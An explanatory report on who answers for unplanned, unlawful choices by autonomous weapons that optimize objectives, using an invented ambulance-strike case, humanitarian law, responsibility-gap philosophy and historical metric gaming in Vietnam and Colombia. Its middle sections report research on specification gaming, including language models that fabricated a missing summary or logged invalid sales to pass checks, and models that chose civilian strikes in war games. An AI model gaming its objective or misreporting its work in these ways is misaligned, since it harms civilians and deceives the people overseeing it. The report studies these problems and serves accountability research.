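# Weapons that optimize mission objectives: unplanned target choices and who answers for them

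## Optimizing weapons and the question of who answers for them

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Naval guns that shoot down incoming missiles on their own have worked this way for decades, and machine learning has widened the range of tasks that armed forces might give to such weapons. International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, binds the people who use them as it binds the users of any other weapon. A weapon that searches for the best way to reach a goal poses a particular difficulty, because it can find an effective but unlawful method that nobody planned.

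An invented example, the ambulance case, shows how this could happen. A commander orders a weapon system to keep an enemy air-defence battery silent for 12 hours. Its makers trained it in simulation with a reward of one point per silent hour. Everyone expects it to strike the launchers, which would silence the battery for 7 hours, until replacement crews get it working again. In training, however, the system found that if it also hits the ambulances that arrive after the first strike, the replacement crews stay away and the battery is silent for 11 hours. It does this in the operation, even though it correctly recognises the vehicles as ambulances. Its objective, the measurable goal that its makers gave it, does not include ambulances, so the system loses no points for destroying them and gains four for the longer silence.

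Had a soldier thought of this plan and carried it out, a prosecutor would know whom to charge.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

States have only recently agreed on a description of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). A UN-backed Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has worked on one under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty. The group's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December 2025, described a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. In September 2026, 128 countries agreed on a text, as *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported in The Express Tribune. Shortly before its adoption, the group's chair put two understandings on record, according to a United Nations transcript. The first is that the description depends on what a system can do, regardless of what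 its designers built it for. The second is that a weapon still meets the description when people specify only a class of targets and the system picks objects within that class. The chair contrasted this with a particular formation that the planners themselves have identified.

A weapon can be autonomous even if a commander can turn it off. *Warfare* (2026), a short reference entry, gives the example of a sentry gun that fires at anything moving within an area. While it is on, it selects and engages targets by itself, usually faster than a person could follow. Opinions differ on how far armed forces already use more capable systems. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that, according to activists, drones able to strike independently have been used in a few conflicts, though not yet widely. The UN talks ended in November 2026 with an agreement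 to continue until 2028 but no commitment to binding rules.

### What the makers can predict

The description covers very different kinds of machines. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), distinguishes systems that follow prescriptive rules from systems that choose actions to achieve preset goals. When assigning blame, it helps to add a third category, trained classifiers, which sort what the sensors pick up.

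A weapon that follows a fixed rule might fire at any object that approaches a ship above a certain speed. Its makers can work out from the rule how the weapon will respond to any input, but they cannot know which inputs it will encounter, and a civilian aircraft may one day satisfy the rule. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from this kind of programming. When people write code line by line, they can inspect, explain and correct it, and every error in it is a programmer's error.

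A classifier's makers train it by showing it many images of launchers and other things, adjusting its numerical weights until it labels them correctly. Matthias stresses that the network contains no list of what it has learned. The makers can only present test images and observe the output. With enough tests, they can estimate how often it will err on similar images, but they can't predict specific errors, such as mistaking a particular ambulance for a launcher. They do know the weapon's purpose, which is to attack whatever it labels a launcher.

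The makers of an optimizer, a system that uses search or learning to find the behaviour that scores highest on a stated objective, may lack even this last piece of knowledge. They specify how behaviour is scored, and the system finds the method. Matthias gives the example of lifts in an office tower that learn to shorten waiting times. Their manufacturer may be able to prove mathematically that the lifts will approach the best possible average, yet be unable to say what one of them will do on a given afternoon. The makers of the ambulance weapon could likewise predict many silent hours but not what the weapon would do to achieve them. Researchers call it specification gaming when a system satisfies the stated objective in a way its makers did not intend.

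Real designs can combine all of these. In *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, Leveringhaus (2022) assumes that any autonomous weapon will have a built-in target category, so a tank-hunting weapon attacks only tanks, even if nobody can say which ones, where or when. A category limited to launchers would have ruled out the ambulance plan in the invented case. The case therefore depends on somebody's decision to let the objective determine what the weapon may strike.

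### What the law requires

Four rules of IHL bear on the case. Distinction requires attackers to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The rule on precautions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose means and methods that keep civilian harm low, and to call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or has special protection. The fourth rule gives this special protection to medical units, ambulances (military or civilian) and their crews. They lose it only if they are used, outside their humanitarian work, for acts harmful to the enemy, and then generally only after a warning has been ignored. Collecting wounded gunners is humanitarian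 work, even if it helps the gunners' army.

The strike on the ambulances is clearly unlawful, and the four extra hours do not change that. Proportionality weighs military advantage against the incidental harm that an attack on a lawful target does to nearby civilians. It does not permit an attack on a protected vehicle, however large the gain. A score that adds up hours will not reflect this prohibition unless somebody writes it in. The duty to take precautions would require a pilot who saw the red cross to break off, but once this weapon was activated, nobody was in a position to stop it from firing on a vehicle it had correctly recognized as an ambulance.

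Whether a commander may use such a weapon at all is a separate question. The expert group's draft of summer 2026 prohibited the use of autonomous weapons whose effects in attack people cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross regards this clause as a way to apply the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks. It also asked states to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by their nature, such as tanks and military radars, which would allow attacks on launchers but not on ambulances. Earlier drafts contained this restriction, but the summer 2026 draft dropped it.

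### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap occurs when someone should answer for a harm but no one fittingly can. Matthias argues that it is just to hold people responsible only if they had control over what happened, which requires that they knew the relevant facts and had real alternatives. With ordinary machines, the operating manual shows who has control. The manufacturer specifies what the machine will do, and an operator who follows the manual can predict the results and accepts responsibility for them. If the machine departs from the specification, the manufacturer is responsible. In Matthias's example, a man who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

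Learning machines upset the arrangement. Matthias imagines that one of the adaptive lifts leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and he misses a costly meeting. The manufacturer could neither predict nor prevent this, because the lift had changed its own parameters in response to the building's traffic. Nor can the manufacturer defend itself by saying that 97% of lifts run close to their best, since that statistic doesn't guarantee how a lift will behave in a single case. Matthias concedes that a manufacturer who hid the dangers could be at fault for selling the lifts, but he treats that as a different charge. He holds that nobody had enough control over the lift's behaviour to be justly blamed for it.

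The manual test does not clearly settle who is responsible for the ambulance weapon's strike. The weapon achieved the result in its specification, which suggests that the operator is responsible. But the specification did not describe the actions the weapon would take, so the operator could not use it to predict them. Other parts of the argument fit this case less well. Matthias is most worried about machines that keep learning in the field and make mistakes on the way to good performance. The ambulance weapon learned in a simulator, where its makers could have examined its behavior before anyone fielded it. The strike was the best plan found in training rather than an exploratory mistake.

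In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, applies the problem to war. He starts from the moral condition that a war is fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. Respect for the enemy requires this, and bereaved relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. A weapon is impermissible if its nature typically leaves nobody to hold responsible, though isolated accidents do not make it so. He then imagines an AI-directed aircraft that bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms. He stipulates that there was no targeting error or confusion in its orders, and that it had reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden.

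Sparrow considers who could be held responsible: the programmer, the commanding officer or the machine. Programmers are to blame if they were negligent, but if they warned the buyer that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, whoever deploys it takes on that risk. More importantly, a system that learns from its surroundings can make choices its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow likens blaming them for those choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving their care.

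Sparrow accepts that an officer can be responsible for a weapon that is merely unpredictable, just as officers who order artillery fire accept that shells may land off target and remain responsible when they do. He rejects the comparison for weapons that really choose their own targets, because the officer's orders would influence what the machine does without determining it, and the officer would be punished for decisions they never controlled. As for blaming the machine itself, Sparrow argues that blame presupposes the possibility of punishment, and that punishment presupposes something that can suffer in a way people would find morally compelling. He saw no such machine being designed, and added that an army that had one would gain nothing by risking it in place of a soldier.

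He compares the result to the use of child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them and understand too little to answer for their own actions. Deploying such a weapon is therefore unfair either to its victims, because nobody answers for the harm done to them, or to the officer who takes the blame.

How far this applies to an optimizer depends on what "choosing" means. Sparrow's machine has something like beliefs and values, which it can revise, and he contrasts a fully autonomous agent with one whose actions serve the ends of others. The ambulance weapon's only end was one that people had written down for it, so the claim that its autonomy cuts the link to its makers and users is weak. They still did not foresee what it would do, and Matthias's argument addresses that problem more directly than Sparrow's.

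### An order carried out

The Geneva talks have largely ruled out holding the machine itself responsible. *Box V* (2026), a statement to the expert group by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, welcomed draft wording that responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines. Governments disagree about whether existing law is enough to hold humans accountable. Russia and the United States, among others, say it is, ThePrint reported in March 2026, while other states want new rules to close what they see as gaps in accountability.

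According to the no-gap argument, it is always fitting to hold some person or institution responsible for what an autonomous weapon does. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, turn Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers against him, arguing that when child soldiers kill unjustly, the adults who armed and led them are responsible, because it is negligent to give a dangerous tool to someone not competent to use it. Leveringhaus grants that deployers cannot know in advance exactly what the weapon will do at a particular moment, but argues that they know it is likely to do something unforeseen and choose to impose that risk on whoever is in the area. The state can also answer for the weapon by paying reparations, even where no officer is to blame.

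An optimizer is the hard case for this position because the weapon carried out its order without malfunctioning. Negligence is easy to recognise when a tool is incompetent, but this one was good at its task. UNIDIR defines failure as, among other things, a system's inability to perform as intended or designed. The ambulance weapon performed as designed, but whether it performed as intended depends on whether "intended" refers to the objective specified in its reward or to what the commander wanted. UNIDIR also quotes machine-learning researchers who count harm from a wrongly specified objective as an accident, so by their definition an accident can happen without a malfunction.

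The usual rule for officers also supports two opposing answers. In Simpson and Müller's account of Sparrow's view, a commander is responsible for what follows when subordinates comply with her orders, but not for what they do in defiance of them. The strike on the ambulances complied with the order and served it better than the plan she had in mind, by 11 hours to 7, so on that reading she is responsible for it. Yet she neither ordered nor foresaw an attack on ambulances. Leveringhaus takes from the philosopher Michael Walzer a just-war test for harm to non-combatants, which requires, among other things, that the attacker neither intend the harm nor use it as a means. In the ambulance case no human being intended the harm, but it was the means, because the medics' deaths kept the replacement crews away.

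Several people have to deal with this possibility, most of them before the weapon is used. A legal adviser has to tell those who write the objective which effective methods the law forbids. A reviewer examines the weapon before its first use, as Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, requires of states that have joined it. The deployer, the commander who decides to use the weapon in a given operation, must set where, when and against what it may act. If the weapon still destroys ambulances, an investigator has to establish whether the fault lay in the machine or in the objective, and a court has to decide what the deployer and the state owe.

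## Predicting whether an optimizer will find a plan nobody intended

The legal adviser, the reviewer and the deployer could each prevent the strike on the ambulances if they knew training was likely to produce it. Whether they can predict this depends on how specification gaming arises and how often it has appeared in systems researchers could watch closely.

### Where the score and the intention part

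Most objectives are measurable proxies for something that nobody can measure directly. The commander in the ambulance case wants the battery out of action by lawful means. The makers count silent hours instead, because the count works for the plans they have in mind. If striking half the launchers silences the battery for 3 hours and striking all of them silences it for 7, the plan with the higher score is also the one the commander prefers. An optimizer goes beyond those plans. It tries variations on a plan, keeps those that score higher and varies them again. The wider it searches, the more of its candidates are plans that nobody considered when choosing the measure, and the more likely it is that one of them scores well for an unwelcome reason.

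The table ranks four plans by score and by what the commander wants.

| Plan | Silent hours | Rank by score | Rank by the commander's wishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 4th | 3rd |
| Strike half the launchers | 3 | 3rd | 2nd |
| Strike all the launchers | 7 | 2nd | 1st |
| Strike all the launchers and the ambulances | 11 | 1st | 4th |

Without the last row, the two rankings would be identical.

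Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, built a formal definition on reversals of this kind (reward hacking is another name for specification gaming). They speak of policies, where a policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, for every situation. J₁(π) stands for the total reward that a policy π earns on average under one reward function, with later rewards discounted, and J₂(π) for its total under another. The two reward functions are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

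J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Suppose J₁ counts the silent hours a plan produces and J₂ measures how well the plan meets the commander's wishes. Plan π strikes all the launchers, and plan π′ also strikes the ambulances. Switching from π to π′ raises J₁ from 7 to 11 but lowers J₂, so the pair of objectives J₁ and J₂ is hackable.

An objective can omit some things without causing a reversal. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to its owner. If the owner rewards it only for the attic and the bedroom, a choice of rooms that scores higher is never worth less to her. If she rewards it only for the attic, cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, although she would prefer the two rooms. Roughly, omissions are harmless if everything omitted matters no more in total than any single thing included.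 The ambulance objective fails this test because it omits the protection of medical units, which no number of silent hours can outweigh.

Even the harmless version of the cleaning reward is safe only if the robot cleans a given room every day or never. Suppose it can also clean the attic on half of all days and do nothing else. That earns half a point a day on average, while cleaning the kitchen every day earns nothing, yet the owner would rather have the clean kitchen. Skalse and colleagues prove that once the set of policies includes every policy that mixes actions by probability, two reward functions can avoid all reversals only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. The proof relies on expected reward being a weighted sum of how often a policy takes each action in each situation. Unless the two sets of weights agree, some small shift in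 behaviour raises one sum and lowers the other. For a finite list of policies, useful proxies without reversals do exist.

The theorem is of limited use for prediction because, under it, almost every objective for a flexible weapon counts as hackable, including those that would never cause trouble. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that hackability does not determine whether the resulting behaviour is good, bad or catastrophic. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a narrower definition, under which reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than a baseline policy, such as typical human driving. If the baseline is a competent human crew that strikes only the launchers, the ambulance plan counts as hacking under this definition too. But people can apply the definition only after the policy has been trained, and only if they can judge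 the policy's true value.

Good behaviour early in training does not rule out an unintended plan later either. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments in which the proxy and the true reward rose together at first, then the true reward suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising. They also cite Pan and colleagues, who deliberately built imperfect proxies for nine settings and found that optimizing them led to reward hacking in five.

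### Flawed objectives and gaps in the rules

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 cases in which AI systems surprised the people working on them. The researchers involved supplied 16 of the accounts, and the rest come from their publications and interviews. The paper divides the cases of reward hacking by where the fault lay. In some, the reward itself was flawed, and the fix is usually to change what the system earns points for. In others, the reward was reasonable, but the environment (the simulated world and its rules) allowed something its designers had not thought to forbid, and the fix is to repair the environment. The boundary is fuzzy because the reward and the environment together define the task.

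A boat-racing game is the standard example of a flawed reward. Researchers trained an agent on the game's own score, assuming it would reflect progress in the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle forever, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. Although it repeatedly caught fire and crashed into other boats, it scored on average 20% more than human players. Rewards based on human judgement can also be flawed. When people judged from a screen whether a simulated robot hand was holding an object, the hand learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it.

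*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) cites Pan and colleagues' division of reward flaws into misweighting, ontological and scope errors. The ambulance weapon's makers could commit any of these even if they considered more than silent hours. Subtracting only two hours for destroying the ambulances would be a misweighting error, because the plan would still win by 9 to 7. An ontological error measures the wrong thing, such as radio silence when the commander cares whether the battery can fire. A scope error measures the right thing over too small an area or too short a time, such as counting civilian harm only during the first strike.

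The best-known gaps in an environment come from a simulated game of hide-and-seek by Baker and colleagues, which Dharna and colleagues retell. Two teams of agents played in a space with movable blocks, ramps and walls. The hiders earned reward for staying out of sight, the seekers for finding them, and the hiders had a head start. In early versions the playing area had no edge, and the hiders always won by using their head start to grab a wall and run backwards with it forever, keeping it between themselves and the seekers. The researchers then enclosed the area and penalized agents for leaving it.

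After that, the teams developed the kind of play the researchers had hoped for. Hiders wedged blocks into the entrances of rooms and locked them, and seekers learned to use ramps to get over the walls. The next strategies exploited errors in the simulated physics. Seekers brought a box to a locked ramp, jumped onto the box and rode it to the hiders' shelter. This worked because agents could apply force to themselves even when they were not touching the ground. Hiders found that if they pushed a ramp into a corner at the right angle, it passed through the outer wall and the seekers could no longer use it. Training rewarded both the intended strategies and the physics exploits, because both won games.

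In another case, the researchers' expertise misled them about what was possible. Simulations of walking robots usually end a trial once the robot's torso drops below a set height. This saves computing time and keeps thrashing on the ground from distorting the assessment of earlier, successful steps. Batra and colleagues wanted to find as many different gaits as they could, and sorted them by the share of time each foot spent on the ground. A share of 0 seemed impossible, because a walking robot has to put its feet down. Then they removed the height rule to see what would happen. The simulated humanoid immediately fell over and learned to propel itself with its hips, gliding along with its torso and hands in the air and its feet rarely touching the ground. The height rule was meant to make training efficient, but it had also hidden this way of moving.

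Whether a weapon's unintended plan works outside the simulator depends on the kind of flaw it exploits. Box surfing relies on faulty physics and would fail with a real box, but a plan that exploits a flawed objective in an accurate simulator will also work in the field. The closest civilian parallel to the ambulance plan comes from a fusion reactor. Researchers trained a controller to keep the reactor's plasma stable by adjusting its magnetic coils, and it worked on the real machine. But it did so partly with coils meant for another purpose, which put heavy mechanical strain on the reactor. Human engineers knew not to use the coils this way, but nobody had built that rule into the controller's training. The reactor's physicists asked the researchers not to repeat it, so the researchers trained a new controller without access to those coils.

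The fact that one optimizer found no unintended plan is also weak evidence that a stronger one won't. In the dungeon game NetHack, researchers asked agents to find a character called the Oracle several levels down. An agent trained partly on a language model's estimates of progress succeeded 40% of the time, which no earlier method had managed, but it did so without leaving the first level. It hunted for a yellow mould and ate it, which made the player hallucinate and the monsters on the screen change shape at random. When a monster next to the player looked like the Oracle, the reward function counted the task as complete. Earlier algorithms had trained in the same environment without finding this trick.

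### How often language models do it

Dharna and colleagues chose their cases because they were surprising, so the collection cannot show how common gaming is. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) measured rates in eight settings built so that a language model could score well by doing something its developers and users did not intend. In one, the model records sales on the last day of the quarter and can reach its quota only by logging an invalid sale. In another, it has to complete a set of written tasks, but one of the task files is empty, and the checking program tests only whether every answer is present and in the right format. In one run of that task set, a model read the checking program and then made up a summary of the missing article. All the leading models tested gamed the specification at least some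 of the time in most of the settings.

To see what drives this, the researchers compared four pairs of openly available models before and after reasoning training, a form of reinforcement learning in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, here mostly for correct solutions to problems such as mathematics and coding. In every pair, the model gamed more often after the training, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The increase averaged 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. Some of it may reflect greater skill, because before the training the models sometimes could not get far enough in the harder settings to exploit them. Weapon makers also want skilled systems, so an increase that comes from skill still matters to them. Letting models reason for longer had a weaker effect that varied by setting.

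Gaming became less common, but did not stop, when the researchers told the models not to use the particular exploit available in each setting. The rate fell for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had started low. It fell almost to zero in the sales setting but much less in the coding ones. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues expect such instructions to help less in practice, because people can prohibit a specific exploit only if they already know about it. A weapon's makers are somewhat better placed, because part of their list of prohibitions exists before anyone runs the optimizer. For example, the law of war already protects ambulances.

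The models in these experiments are older and weaker than today's, and none of them controlled a weapon. Even so, the results make it foreseeable that a capable optimizer with a loosely specified objective will sometimes game it, though they are much less help in predicting how it will do so.

### Unintended tactics in simulated combat

Optimizers were finding unexpected ways to win war games long before modern machine learning. *EURISKO* (1983), a paper by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, describes an early case. His program of the same name searched for new concepts and rules of thumb, and he used it to design a fleet for a tournament of the science-fiction war game Traveller, in which each player had a budget of a trillion credits. His opponents mostly relied on a few large, powerful ships. Lenat guided the program's search, which led to a large number of slow ships with many small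 weapons, and this fleet won in 1981. The organisers changed the rules, and Lenat won again in 1982 with a fleet that destroyed its own damaged ships so that they would not slow the others down. The rules allowed both fleets, but a real admiral would also have had to consider the crews.

In 2020 the US defence research agency DARPA held the AlphaDogfight Trials, in which AI agents flew simulated F-16 fighters against each other. The winning agent, from the company Heron Systems, then beat an experienced Air Force pilot 5–0, as Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues report in *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (2021). It relied heavily on head-on gun passes, firing as the two aircraft flew towards each other. Training rules forbid human pilots to practise these attacks because the aircraft could collide. The simulator did not include that rule, and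 it gave the agent its opponent's exact position, which the agent would not have in a real aircraft. The gun passes violated no law of war, and they might succeed in a real fight if a commander accepted the risk of losing the aircraft. But they show that a simulation can omit a safety rule when its designers consider only which aircraft shoots down the other.

Military researchers also train agents in commercial strategy games, partly because suitable military simulators are hard to find. Goecks and colleagues at the US Army's research laboratory adapted StarCraft II to train an "artificial commander". They cite an earlier study that warned against relying on such games because their rules are fixed and AI agents regularly exploit them. Dharna and colleagues describe two loopholes that agents found in a set of StarCraft II battles widely used for research.

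Agents found two loopholes in these battles that the score alone would not have revealed. The designers rewarded agents for damaging enemy units, including the shields that protect some of them. Some shields regenerate, so the agents spared units they could have destroyed, let the shields recover and attacked again, collecting the reward each time. In other experiments, without rewards for partial progress, the success rate rose steadily and the researchers thought the agents were learning to fight. When they watched the battles, they saw that the agents were leaving the area in which the research software controlled them. This handed command to the game's built-in program, which was good enough to win.

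### Civilian targets that no score rewarded

In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) tested how language models choose targets. GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 each played a fictional air war 30 times. In each run, a single model made the decisions for all six countries over 14 turns. It could choose up to three actions per country per turn, not counting messages. The 30 available actions ranged from peace talks to air strikes, and five were attacks on civilian objects, such as a hospital or a refugee camp.

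Every model chose a civilian strike in at least some runs. Gemini-2.5 did so in 16.7% of its runs, GPT-4o in about a third and LLaMA-3.1 in 66.7%. These strikes were a small share of the models' choices. Even LLaMA-3.1 averaged 3.47 per run, out of as many as 252 choices. They became more common as the crisis went on. Across all the models, at least one civilian strike occurred in 2.5% of the first four turns and in 25.3% of the last five.

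The results fit indifference to the law of war, or at least a failure to apply it unprompted, better than specification gaming. The models had no score to maximize. Their instructions were to consider their country's objectives and to treat their decisions as if they had real consequences for human lives, with no mention of the law of war. The list of actions stated that an attack on the refugee camp would cause extensive civilian harm, so the models were not exploiting a gap between a measure and its purpose. Drinkall cautions that half the listed actions were attacks, which may have encouraged aggression, and the study had no human players for comparison.

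An evaluator can test for indifference by stating the law in the instructions and checking whether the unlawful strikes stop. Testing for gaming instead requires giving the system its objective and letting it search. If a planning system has both faults, the search would turn up unlawful plans that nothing in its training discouraged.

A widely repeated story about a combat drone gaming its objective describes events that never happened. At a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton of the US Air Force described a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites and killed its operator for vetoing strikes. After newspapers around the world reported the story, Hamilton explained that he had misspoken and that it was a thought experiment. The Air Force denied having run such a simulation. The story illustrates how a badly written objective could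 go wrong, but it isn't evidence that this has happened.

A badly confined test could do harm even if its objective were sound. Suppose testers ask a language model to break into simulated computer systems, but a configuration error leaves it connected to the internet, and it breaks into a real organisation's systems instead. In Dharna and colleagues' terms, this would be a gap in the environment more than a flawed reward, because the testers wanted the model to break into something, but the boundary meant to confine the attack was missing.

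### What simulations can reveal about a fielded weapon

A simulation is most informative when it turns up a bad plan. If the ambulance weapon attacks ambulances in the simulator, its makers learn that the objective permits this and can change the objective before anyone is hurt. They have to watch what the weapon does, as the StarCraft researchers did, because the score measures only silent hours. If no bad plan appears, they learn much less, since a longer or stronger search might still find one.

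Some plans succeed only because the simulator is wrong. Dharna and colleagues describe another case, in which Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent inside a neural network that simulated the shooting game Doom. The agent found a way of moving that kept the simulated monsters from firing and sometimes extinguished fireballs as they formed. A policy like this fails in the actual game even though it does very well in the simulation.

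*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines exploitable world models by analogy with hackable rewards. A model is exploitable if one policy does better than another in the model but worse in reality. The paper proves that this is essentially unavoidable when the set of policies is large. Limiting the system to a finite list of policies makes safe proxy rewards possible but does not guarantee a safe simulator. The paper also derives a time horizon within which a weaker form of safety holds, so a simulator is a better guide to short plans than to long ones.

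An optimizer can also exploit things in the real world that a simulator leaves out. Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to configure a real circuit board, aiming for a steady 25-kilohertz signal. The algorithm earned a nearly perfect score by turning the board into a radio receiver that picked up signals from nearby computers, which nobody would have thought to include in a simulation of the board.

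A simulator without medics would have the same weakness. A weapon trained in it could not find the plan of attacking ambulances to keep replacement crews away, and it would pass any test for that plan run in the same simulator. If its behaviour could not change after testing, it would not find the plan in the field either, though it might still hit an ambulance by mistake. If it kept searching for plans during the operation, where there are real ambulances, it could find this one, and its makers' tests would not have warned them.

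## Checking the objective against what armies have done under similar measures

The makers of the ambulance weapon can check its objective against military history as well as in simulation. Armies have often judged their own soldiers by a number, and soldiers have found ways to raise it that did nothing for the war effort. Real wars involve farmers, villages and medics, so their history can expose flaws in an objective that would not show up in a simplified simulator.

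Economists call the problem Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, was writing in 1975 about monetary policy, where statistical patterns tended to break down when central bankers tried to use them for control. A count of enemy dead can fail in the same way. It may help track the course of a war while nobody gains from a higher count, but once promotion depends on it, soldiers have a reason to raise it by whatever means are easiest.

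### The body count in the Mekong Delta

From December 1968 to May 1969, the US Army's Ninth Infantry Division carried out Operation Speedy Express in the Mekong Delta, a densely populated rice-growing region. The operation aimed to bring the population under the control of the South Vietnamese government. Progress was hard to measure, so the army counted enemy dead. The division claimed 10,899 kills but captured only 748 weapons, about one for every 15 dead.

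In *Pacification's Deadly Price*, a report for Newsweek, Buckley (1972) asked the military to explain the gap. One officer said the troops had shot the Viet Cong guerrillas before they could get to their weapons, and a spokesman said many guerrillas had no firearms of their own. Buckley considered the first answer highly implausible and the second false, because overwhelming evidence showed that the Viet Cong were well armed. At the hospital in the provincial capital, he found that 1,431 of the 1,882 civilians treated for war wounds during the operation had been hit by US fire. An American official told him that at least 5,000 of the dead were civilians. The Army's inspector general estimated 5,000 to 7,000 civilian casualties, a term that can include the wounded.

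A sergeant in the division had already described how this happened, in an anonymous letter to the Army's chief of staff in 1970. Type Investigations published the story decades later, after a reporter found the letter in the US National Archives. The sergeant wrote that the unit's policy was to shoot anyone who ran, and that helicopters would hover over a man in a field until he got scared and ran. To explain the missing weapons, soldiers reported that bullets had destroyed them or that they had fallen into a canal, even in the dry season, when many canals were empty. The sergeant knew of no direct order to shoot civilians, only of constant pressure for a big body count. Colonel Ira Hunt, the division commander's deputy, denied that this pressure had led to mass killing. Several other officers who served there supported the sergeant's account.

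Careers also depended on the body count. An internal Army review of the letter said that an officer's career could be made or destroyed in Vietnam. It said the pressure to kill indiscriminately, or at least to report every dead Vietnamese as an enemy, was practically irresistible where rest leave and decorations also depended on the count. The division's commander, Julian Ewell, later led a larger command, and his superior called the division's performance "magnificent". Army records indicate that nobody in the division was court-martialed for killing civilians during the operation.

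Some of this was lying, such as the stories about the canals. But a soldier who believed that anyone who ran was Viet Cong could also raise the count without lying, by shooting a farmer and reporting it as an enemy death.

### Colombia's false positives

Colombia provides better statistical evidence, because researchers have data from before, during and after a period of strong rewards. Álvaro Uribe, who became president in 2002, expanded the army and pushed it to fight left-wing guerrillas harder. Soldiers could earn leave, medals and promotion for combat kills. A secret 2005 directive added payments for killing or capturing members of illegal armed groups. The payments were meant for outside informants, but the directive did not explicitly exclude soldiers, some of whom received money. The directive set no limit on the number of rewards for low-ranking guerrillas, and soldiers could use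 intelligence gathered after a killing to justify it.

Soldiers abducted civilians or lured them to remote places, killed them, put weapons on the bodies and reported them as guerrillas killed in combat. Colombians call these cases "false positives". The staging was sometimes careless, and one victim had his boots on the wrong feet.

Acemoglu, Fergusson and colleagues (2020), in *The Perils of High-Powered Incentives*, modelled the choice that officers faced. An officer can put effort into fighting guerrillas or into murdering civilians and disguising them. The officer's reward depends on a single number, which adds the real combat kills to the false ones that pass as real. In the simplest version, where one kind of effort makes the other neither easier nor harder, the officer's best choice is

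bad effort = s × k × α / c.

Here s is the strength of the reward, and k is how much the officer cares about it, for instance because a promotion is near. α, which runs from 0 to 1, is how easily a murdered civilian passes as a dead guerrilla, and c is how much the bad effort burdens the officer. Doubling the reward doubles the bad effort. If courts investigate so well that α is 0, no reward produces bad effort.

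The model therefore predicts the largest rise in false positives where officers care most about promotion and where courts are weak. Colonels had the most to gain, because the step from colonel to general is the hardest in a Colombian officer's career. The army had grown so quickly that it had to put colonels in charge of brigades, a post it had previously reserved for generals.

The researchers tested these predictions on 893 municipalities from 2000 to 2010, and treated 2003 to 2008 as the period of strong rewards. Their data on killings came from a Jesuit research organisation that draws on press reports and local clergy. They measured how weak the courts were by the share of complaints against public officials that concerned the judiciary. The table gives the average number of deaths per municipality per year.

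| Deaths | 2000–2002 | 2003–2008 | 2009–2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilians whom the army reported as rebels | 0.022 | 0.207 | 0.008 |
| Actual rebels killed by government forces | 1.267 | 0.868 | 0.185 |

False positives rose about ninefold while real kills fell, which is hard to explain if the civilians were caught in heavier fighting. Differences between places also count against that explanation. During the reward years, false positives increased more where colonels led a larger share of the brigades and where courts were weaker. Real kills also rose more where colonels led a larger share of the brigades, but not where courts were weaker. The rewards did not evidently improve security, since guerrilla attacks did not fall where the incentives were strongest.

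Acemoglu and colleagues say that their estimates are not causal effects, and that they cannot rule out the influence of other changes over the same years. However, the affected municipalities were not already on a different path before 2003, and the differences disappeared once the rewards ended, which supports their interpretation. They calculate that putting generals in charge everywhere would have reduced false positives by only 6% to 7%, and bringing all courts up to the best level by only about 10%. Neither figure estimates the effect of dropping the rewards altogether, which they think may have been much larger.

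The Special Jurisdiction for Peace, a tribunal Colombia set up after its 2016 peace agreement with the FARC guerrillas, counted at least 6,402 victims between 2002 and 2008. In September 2025 it sentenced 12 former members of one battalion, who had admitted their part in 135 killings, to eight years of restorative work instead of prison. It had already charged General Mario Montoya, head of the army from 2006 to 2008, over killings by troops he commanded before then, and accused him of pressing subordinates for combat deaths. He rejected the charges.

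Investigators thus pursued both the killers and some of those who had demanded numbers. By early 2014, according to press reports that Acemoglu and colleagues cite, 4,262 members of the armed forces were under investigation, 401 of them officers. But the cases against commanders grew out of their subordinates' crimes. In the ambulance case no soldier murdered anyone to improve a score, so an investigator cannot start with a killer and work up the chain of command.

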